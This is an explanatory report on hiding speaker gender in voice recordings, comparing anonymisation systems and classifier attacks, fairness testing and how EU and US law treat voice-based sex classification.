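Resynthesis causes nearly all of the extra recognition errors, and hiding gender adds almost none. Resynthesised speech sounded less natural than the original to nineteen listeners, but hiding gender made it no worse. On a scale from 1 (male) to 5 (female), voices with gender hidden averaged close to 3, though the ratings varied widely.

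An attacker who is right three times in four still learns a lot. In the third row, every speaker had the same embedding and the same target for the mean and spread of their pitch, yet the retrained attacker was right 79% of the time. The remaining information about sex must have been in the movement of the pitch or in the features that describe the words. This casts doubt on Noé and colleagues' assumption that those features contain no such information.

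RASO, a newer system described by Qu, Panariello and colleagues (2025) in *Reference-free Adversarial Sex Obfuscation in Speech*, modifies the sound more directly. They trained it to shift average pitch towards a neutral value, alter the lower part of the spectrum and make a gender classifier's output as uncertain as possible. They compared it with the 2022 system and with an anonymiser based on a neural codec, a network that compresses sound into a short sequence of symbols.

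| Recordings | Fixed attacker | Retrained attacker | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | – | 1.8% |
| 2022 system | 63.1% | 83.6% | 2.5% |
| Neural codec anonymiser | 51.4% | 67.9% | 5.9% |
| RASO | 44.6% | 52.8% | 2.5% |

The 2022 system lost more than half of its apparent protection when the attacker retrained. The retrained attacker was also eight points more accurate here than in the earlier paper, so results against a retrained attacker depend on how good that attacker is.

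RASO's 44.6% is weak evidence because the fixed attacker is the same classifier that Qu and colleagues used to train the system. The 52.8% is much better evidence and is close to chance, but the test had only 40 speakers. If the attacker tends to get all of a person's recordings right or all of them wrong, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the true accuracy could be as high as two thirds. Qu and colleagues didn't ask listeners how natural the speech sounded.

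Developers of voice assistants have also made gender-ambiguous voices, and speech from different speakers could be resynthesized in the same one. In *Generating Multilingual Gender-Ambiguous Text-to-Speech Voices* (2022), Markopoulos, Maniati and colleagues generated ten such voices by picking points between the male and female speakers in an embedding space. Listeners found five of them more ambiguous than a voice made by simply averaging all the speakers. In three languages, the two most ambiguous voices scored 3.0 to 3.6 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.7 to 4.9 for real recordings.

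### What voice anonymisation does to gender

Voice anonymisation aims to hide who is speaking. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 edition of the VoicePrivacy Challenge, the main public comparison of anonymisation systems. Each system had to replace the speaker's voice with that of a "pseudo-speaker" while preserving the words and the emotion. The challenge scored how well an attacker could match recordings to people, but not how well the systems hid gender.

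Anonymising a voice often hides the speaker's gender as well as their identity, because the pseudo-speaker may be of either gender. In tests by Rahman and colleagues, the fixed MLP's accuracy for gender fell from 99% to 47% and 53% on two of the challenge's baseline systems, and to 67% on a third, the neural codec anonymiser. About two thirds of the speakers in their source collection are men, so always answering "male" might be as accurate as the MLP was on the third system. But Qu and colleagues found that retraining added 16 points to accuracy against that system, so the other two may also hide gender less well than these results suggest.

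Four systems from one team picked a pseudo-speaker of the other gender, which may help to hide identity but would be a poor way to hide gender. A classifier that correctly labels 97% of ordinary voices would correctly label only 3% of swapped ones, but an attacker who knew about the swap would reverse the answers and be back at 97%. Choosing the pseudo-speaker at random avoids this problem.

The most thorough approach is to transcribe the speech and have a synthetic voice read out the text. The new recording can then disclose gender only through the words. One system in the 2024 challenge did this and reached an EER of 49.5% for identity. The word error rate doubled from 1.9% to 3.8%, which many uses could tolerate. The loss of emotion is more serious. Software that recognised the speaker's emotion 71% of the time in the original recordings did so 31% of the time in the new ones, and guessing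 among the four emotions would be right 25% of the time.

Later attacks showed that the challenge had overestimated how well the anonymisers protected identity. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025), teams built stronger attackers against seven of them, and the best lowered the EER by 7 to 18 points, even though the original attacker had already trained on anonymised speech. The 2026 protocol uses an even stronger attacker, pretrained on large amounts of converted speech, so *LiveAnon* (2026) warns against comparing its EERs with those from 2024. There seems to have been no such contest for gender, so the published figures for hiding gender are probably too optimistic as well.

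### Is the protection equal for women and men?

The EER can't show whether a defence hides women's gender better than men's, because it is defined at the threshold where both error rates are the same. To measure the difference, one would have to fix the threshold in advance and count the errors for women and men separately. In a listening test by Noé and colleagues, giving everyone the same average embedding changed how listeners heard the men but did not have the intended effect on the women, which hints that the difference can be large.

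There is more evidence about hiding a speaker's identity. On unprotected speech in the 2024 challenge, the equal error rate (EER) was 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men, so the attacker recognised men much more reliably. *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) reports that the McAdams method left most of this difference in place, with EERs of 12.9% for women and 2.1% for men on the development recordings. Systems that replace the voice can remove or reverse the difference. One had EERs of 34% for women and 20% for men, another had 24% and 37%, and five had gaps below half a percentage point.

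Some of these gaps may come from the attacker's training data. In *VoxAnon*, Dufour, Magron and Rouvier (2026) trained four attackers on sets of 1,000 speakers and tested them on original speech and the output of three anonymisers, using equal numbers of women and men. When the training set had more men, men were easier to re-identify in 12 of the 16 combinations of attacker and speech type. With a balanced training set, the split was close to even.

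Gaps between men and women remained for individual pairs of anonymiser and attacker, but neither gender consistently had the higher EER. With one anonymiser, the EER was 32.4% for men and 28.4% for women against one attacker, but 27.7% for men and 32.8% for women against another. The attackers tried to match recordings from only 25 women and 25 men, so differences of four or five points could easily be chance. Anyone who calls an anonymiser unfair to women or to men should say which attacker they used.

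### Fairness tests need the gender label

Dufour and colleagues could make this comparison only because they knew the speakers' genders, as any test for an accuracy gap between genders requires. A company that receives only protected speech can't find out whether its speech recognition makes more errors for women.

It could try to infer the labels, but then better protection makes the test worse. Suppose there are equally many women and men, and the company infers gender with accuracy a for both. If its mistakes are unrelated to the recognition errors, then

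measured gap = (2a − 1) × true gap

If the word error rate were 8% for women and 6% for men, and the company inferred speakers' gender with the 75.9% accuracy of the retrained attacker on the 2022 system, it would measure a gap of about one percentage point instead of two. With the 52.8% accuracy for RASO, it would measure about a tenth of a point and conclude that it treats everyone equally.

Concealment can also prevent discrimination, since an employer who hears only neutral voices can't reject women based on their voices. But it can introduce new errors. Lin and colleagues point out that speech carries words, identity and accent in the same signal, so removing one attribute often damages the others. If resynthesis blurs women's consonants more than men's, recognition will get worse for women, and only a test with gender labels would detect the difference.

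The practical solution is to test the protection software on volunteers who state their gender, instead of on the users whose privacy is at stake. A company can run the volunteers' recordings through the same software as everyone else's and compare the error rates, so ordinary users never have to disclose their gender. This works less well for trans and nonbinary speakers, who are already scarce in speech collections and for whom an openly labelled recording is riskiest. It also can't detect a problem that affects only people unlike the volunteers, such as older women with poor microphones.

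## How the law treats classifying people by sex from speech

Few people will run protection software before a phone call, so most depend on the law to limit what the recipient does with their voice. Neither the EU nor the United States bans voice gender classification outright. EU law requires organisations to tell people about it and to have a valid reason for it. US law varies by state and depends mostly on how the classifier works and what a company does with the label.

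### What counts as biometric categorisation

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to the risks of their intended use. It defines a biometric categorisation system as an AI system whose purpose is to assign people to categories based on their biometric data. *Recital 16*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, gives sex as the first example of such a category.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list voice among the behavioural characteristics that can supply biometric data under the EU AI Act. According to the guidelines, the Act differs from EU data protection law in that the data doesn't have to be capable of identifying anyone uniquely. A caller's average pitch can therefore be biometric data under the Act even if thousands of people share it.

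Some programs that infer gender probably fall outside the definition. A speech translation model may choose "diventata" because of the speaker's voice, but its purpose is to translate, not to sort people. A hand-chosen cut-off on mean pitch may not even be an AI system, because the Act isn't meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. Other laws still apply to it. An MLP is covered because it learns its weights from data.

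The definition also exempts a feature that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. One example is facial feature detection in a shopping app that lets customers preview a product on themselves. A company can run a phone line without identifying callers' gender, so it could hardly claim this exemption for sorting callers that way.

### The prohibition leaves out gender

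Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act bans the use of biometric data to infer a person's sexual orientation or sex life, their race, their religious, philosophical or political views, or whether they belong to a trade union. This list, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, does not include sex, gender or gender identity.

The omission of gender looks deliberate. In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a ban on using biometric features to sort people by traits such as ethnicity or gender. The European Parliament's 2023 negotiating position would have banned categorisation by any "sensitive or protected" characteristic, and Parliament gave gender as an example. The final text, which Parliament negotiated with the national governments, has the shorter list without gender.

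A program meant to detect from someone's voice whether they are gay is therefore illegal. The law doesn't clearly cover one meant to detect whether they are transgender, because gender identity is not sexual orientation. This is odd, since a "transgender" label could do much more harm than a "female" or "male" one.

### When a classifier is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, which are legal but subject to stricter rules. Point 1(b) covers biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics". Sex is a protected characteristic in EU discrimination law, so one could reasonably expect point 1(b) to cover categorisation by sex.

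In its consultation draft of the guidelines, the European Commission reads the phrase more narrowly, as covering only the characteristics listed in Article 9(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which don't include gender. One of its examples is a program that personalises advertising by inferring customers' gender from how they type. The Commission considers this biometric categorisation, but not high-risk. The same reasoning should apply to voices. The guidelines wouldn't bind a court even in final form, but the narrow reading will probably hold because one of the Act's recitals also refers to Article 9(1).

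In the same draft, call centre software that analyses customers' voices for anger is high-risk, because emotion recognition has its own entry in Annex III, but software that analyses the same voices for gender is not.

A gender classifier can still become high-risk as part of a larger system. Annex III includes recruitment and credit scoring, and the draft treats connected components as one system if their joint output influences a decision about someone. An employer therefore couldn't avoid the rules by buying the gender classifier and the applicant-ranking program from different companies. At borders, inferring gender isn't high-risk in itself, but according to the European Commission's *Biometrics* page, it could be if the purpose is to assess the risk a traveller poses.

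The developer of a high-risk system must examine the system's data for bias and state its accuracy, including for specific groups of people where appropriate. Reporting only an overall accuracy of 98% would be hard to defend under that rule if the system made far more errors on older women.

These obligations don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed them by 16 months, mainly because technical standards were late. It didn't change the prohibition on biometric categorisation or the duty to inform people.

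| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Prohibition in Article 5(1)(g) | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people, Article 50(3) | 2 August 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |

Systems already on the market by December 2027 generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

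The amendment also lets any developer or user of an AI system process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, if that is strictly necessary to find and correct discrimination and if synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be enough. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. A developer could use such data to measure error rates by ethnic group, but the amendment doesn't require this.

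### The duty to tell people

Article 50(3) affects ordinary voice gender classifiers more than any other part of the Act. It requires an organisation that uses a biometric categorisation system to inform the people exposed to it, whether or not the category is sensitive. The Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, in *Sistemi UI za biometrično kategorizacijo in prepoznavanje čustev*, illustrates this duty with software that estimates age groups from faces.

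According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the transparency duty applies to recordings analysed later as well as to live use. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crimes are exempt.

The organisation has to disclose that the system is operating, but not what it is for, so a caller might hear only "we use biometric categorisation". The GDPR partly fills this gap by requiring organisations to state why they process personal data.

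### Is a voice recording biometric data under the GDPR?

The GDPR applies to any information about an identifiable person, including most voice recordings, whether or not they are biometric. Data counts as biometric only if it comes from technical processing that makes it possible to identify the person uniquely or confirm who they are. A stored phone call isn't biometric data merely because it contains a voice.

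Whether a classifier uses data that legally counts as identifying a person depends on its inputs. Mean pitch can't single anyone out. An x-vector very likely qualifies, because developers train the network that produces it to tell speakers apart.

The strict rules in Article 9 of the GDPR apply to biometric data only if the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. If a company computes an embedding, passes it to a gender MLP and deletes it, it has identified nobody. If it keeps the embedding to recognise the caller next time, Article 9 applies, and the company will usually need explicit consent.

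### Inferred gender and the Mousse ruling

A gender label might indirectly reveal information in Article 9's special categories. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled (C-184/20) that publishing a partner's name can disclose a person's sexual orientation and so falls under Article 9. By analogy, a note that a customer registered as "female" has a voice classified as "male" might count as health data if it suggests that she has transitioned. No ruling appears to have settled this. In the earlier bank example, only one in fourteen such mismatches concerned a trans woman, so a court might find the inference too weak.

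An organisation needs a legal basis to process even ordinary personal data, and it may collect only what its purpose requires. The most relevant case is Mousse (C-394/23), summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025). SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets, made online customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". Mousse, an association that defends LGBT people, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of 64 individuals, according to ILGA-Europe's *Joint statement welcoming CJEU judgment to halt unlawful gender title collection*. The authority rejected the complaint in 2021, and Mousse went to court.

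SNCF Connect wanted customers' titles so it could personalise its messages. The Court of Justice ruled in January 2025 that a title isn't objectively indispensable for selling a ticket, since the company can address everyone politely without one. The company's legitimate interests could justify collecting titles only if it had told customers what those interests were, it collected no more than strictly necessary, and the customers' rights didn't outweigh its interests. Those rights include protection from discrimination based on gender identity. France's highest administrative court then decided against SNCF's practice, according to WindPress' *French Court orders end to mandatory gender titles on train tickets*.

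If a railway can't require customers to give a title for the sake of politeness, a company will struggle to justify guessing one from their voices for the same purpose. Guessing seems worse, because the customer may not notice it and the guess may be wrong. But the Court didn't decide this in Mousse, which concerned a compulsory question on a web form. Companies can still ask for gender in an optional question or get consent to infer it.

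### Wrong guesses and the Deldits ruling

The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate for the purpose they use it for, and gives people the right to have errors corrected. In Deldits (C-247/23), decided in March 2025, an Iranian refugee in Hungary, a trans man, asked the authorities to correct the asylum register, which listed him as female. They refused because he hadn't proved that he'd had surgery.

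The Court of Justice ruled that the authorities had to correct inaccurate data about gender identity. They could ask for reasonable evidence, but not for proof of surgery. The Court also held that accuracy depended on the purpose of the data. If the register recorded gender to identify people, the relevant fact seemed to be the gender the person lived in, not the one assigned at birth.

Suppose a company enters "male" in a trans woman's customer file because a classifier labelled her voice male. If that entry is meant to record her gender, it is inaccurate and she can have it corrected, even if the classifier is right about 98% of other people.

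The case is harder if the file records "voice classified as male, output 0.93", because that is a true statement about what the program did. Britain's data protection authority, which applies nearly the same accuracy rule, advises organisations to mark such inferences as statistical guesses. This sensible advice offers little protection if an employee reads the guess and calls the customer "sir".

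### Illinois and the "voiceprint"

The best-known American law on biometrics is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the iris, retina, hand or face. Before collecting any of these, a private company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release, which can be electronic.

People can sue over a violation without proving any further harm. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated collection from the same person by the same method counts as one violation. A company that unlawfully took voiceprints from 10,000 callers would still risk between $10 million and $50 million in damages.

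The statute doesn't define "voiceprint". In Carpenter v. McDonald's, a customer sued over software that took spoken orders at a drive-through in Illinois. He alleged that it analysed features of the voice, such as pitch and volume, and extracted information including customers' age and gender. McDonald's argued that understanding speech doesn't require a voiceprint. In January 2022 a federal judge let the main claim proceed, because the complaint plausibly described software that measured the customer's voice in a way that could identify him.

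At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't show what the software did. It also doesn't establish that every voice measurement is a voiceprint. In Zellmer v. Meta (2024), a case about faces, a federal appeals court held that the Illinois law covers only data that can identify someone. If courts take the same view of voices, the law probably doesn't cover a classifier that uses mean pitch, but it may well cover one that uses speaker embeddings, even if the company never identifies anyone.

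The statute excludes "demographic data" from its definition of biometric identifiers, so a stored label of "female" is unlikely to be a violation on its own. The law also exempts government agencies and most banks, so it wouldn't help the customers in the bank example. Texas has a similar law that covers voiceprints, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

### American discrimination law

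Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers with at least 15 employees from rejecting applicants because of their sex. This applies whether the employer learned an applicant's sex from a CV or from a classifier. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being transgender is sex discrimination. An employer that rejected people because their voices didn't match their names would run a serious risk of liability under that ruling.

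A hiring program that never outputs a gender but scores women's voices lower is harder to challenge. Title VII covers practices that disadvantage one sex without a business need, even if nobody intended it. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, which leaves them mostly to private plaintiffs. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 also prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and requires them to tell employees and applicants about their use of AI.

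US federal law protects customers less than job applicants from sex discrimination. The federal ban on discrimination in restaurants, hotels and similar businesses covers race, colour, religion and national origin, but not sex. A separate law bans sex discrimination in lending. If an ordinary company kept female callers waiting longer, the callers would usually have to rely on state law, such as the broad protections in Illinois and California. The EU bans sex discrimination in employment and in access to goods and services.

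### Counting speaking time and sorting callers

Two example systems are software like INA's, which measures women's speaking time on television, and a phone line that labels each caller by sex to choose between "sir" and "madam" and to decide which employee answers.

| Question | Speaking time | Callers |
|---|---|---|
| Banned under the AI Act? | No | No |
| High-risk? | Not unless it identifies speakers | Not unless it affects hiring, credit or a similar decision |
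| Must people be told under Article 50(3)? | Possibly | Yes |
| Likely legal basis under the GDPR | Public task | Consent |
| Covered by the Illinois law? | Unlikely without speaker embeddings | Depends on the features |

It is hard to say whether the duty to inform people applies to the television count. The software labels stretches of speech without needing to identify the speaker, so one could argue that it doesn't assign anybody to a category. But many of the speakers are famous, and the Act also covers recordings analysed afterwards. The Act's exemption for scientific research doesn't clearly cover a regulator's routine monitoring, and releasing software as open source doesn't remove the duty. A notice in the forms that guests sign before a broadcast would be a simple precaution.

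Data protection law should be less of an obstacle. A regulator with a legal duty to monitor women's representation can probably rely on its public task as its legal basis, and it can delete the individual labels once it has the totals. The accuracy principle is also easier to satisfy for a national percentage than for a published list of presenters and their supposed genders.

A broadcaster might try to avoid misgendering speakers by recognising their voices and looking up their stated genders. That would be more accurate but subject to stricter rules. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include software that identifies public figures in broadcasting archives by voice.

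The phone line has the weaker legal case. After Mousse, addressing callers as "sir" or "madam" is a poor reason to process their gender, and choosing which employee takes a call by the caller's gender could be discriminatory if it leads to worse service. A recorded message at the start of each call would probably satisfy the AI Act's duty to inform, but not the Illinois requirement of written notice and a release, if that law applies. Asking callers instead of classifying their voices would avoid nearly all these problems.

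### Proposals for a ban

In 2021 the campaign groups All Out, Access Now and Reclaim Your Face asked the European Commission to ban automated recognition of gender and sexual orientation, but they succeeded only on sexual orientation. Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation* reports that more than 20 organisations later signed a letter about the AI Act's guidelines, which listed biometric categorisation by race and gender among its concerns.

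Campaigners argue that no program can know a person's gender identity, and that existing laws come too late for people who never learn that a program classified them. The AI Act has required notice since August 2026, which weakens the second argument somewhat, but only if organisations comply and the people affected understand the notice.

A broad ban would also stop useful work. Parliament's 2023 text had an exception for approved therapeutic uses with consent, which might have allowed some clinical voice-training software. It had no exception for statistics, so it would probably have made INA's count illegal. Ordinary voice-training apps could also have been banned.

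Enforcement would also be difficult. General-purpose speech models can learn to detect a speaker's gender without being trained to, so a ban on all gender inference would cover almost every such model. Enforcing a ban on hand-written pitch rules would require inspecting ordinary phone software. Lawmakers could avoid the first problem by banning a purpose instead of a capability, since the AI Act already defines biometric categorisation by its purpose.

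A narrower ban seems easier to defend. It would forbid using gender inferred from a voice to decide how to treat an individual who hasn't agreed to it. This would cover the phone line and the bank but still allow the television count and voice training. It wouldn't satisfy people who object to any machine assigning gender, and enforcing it would still depend on someone discovering the hidden classifier.
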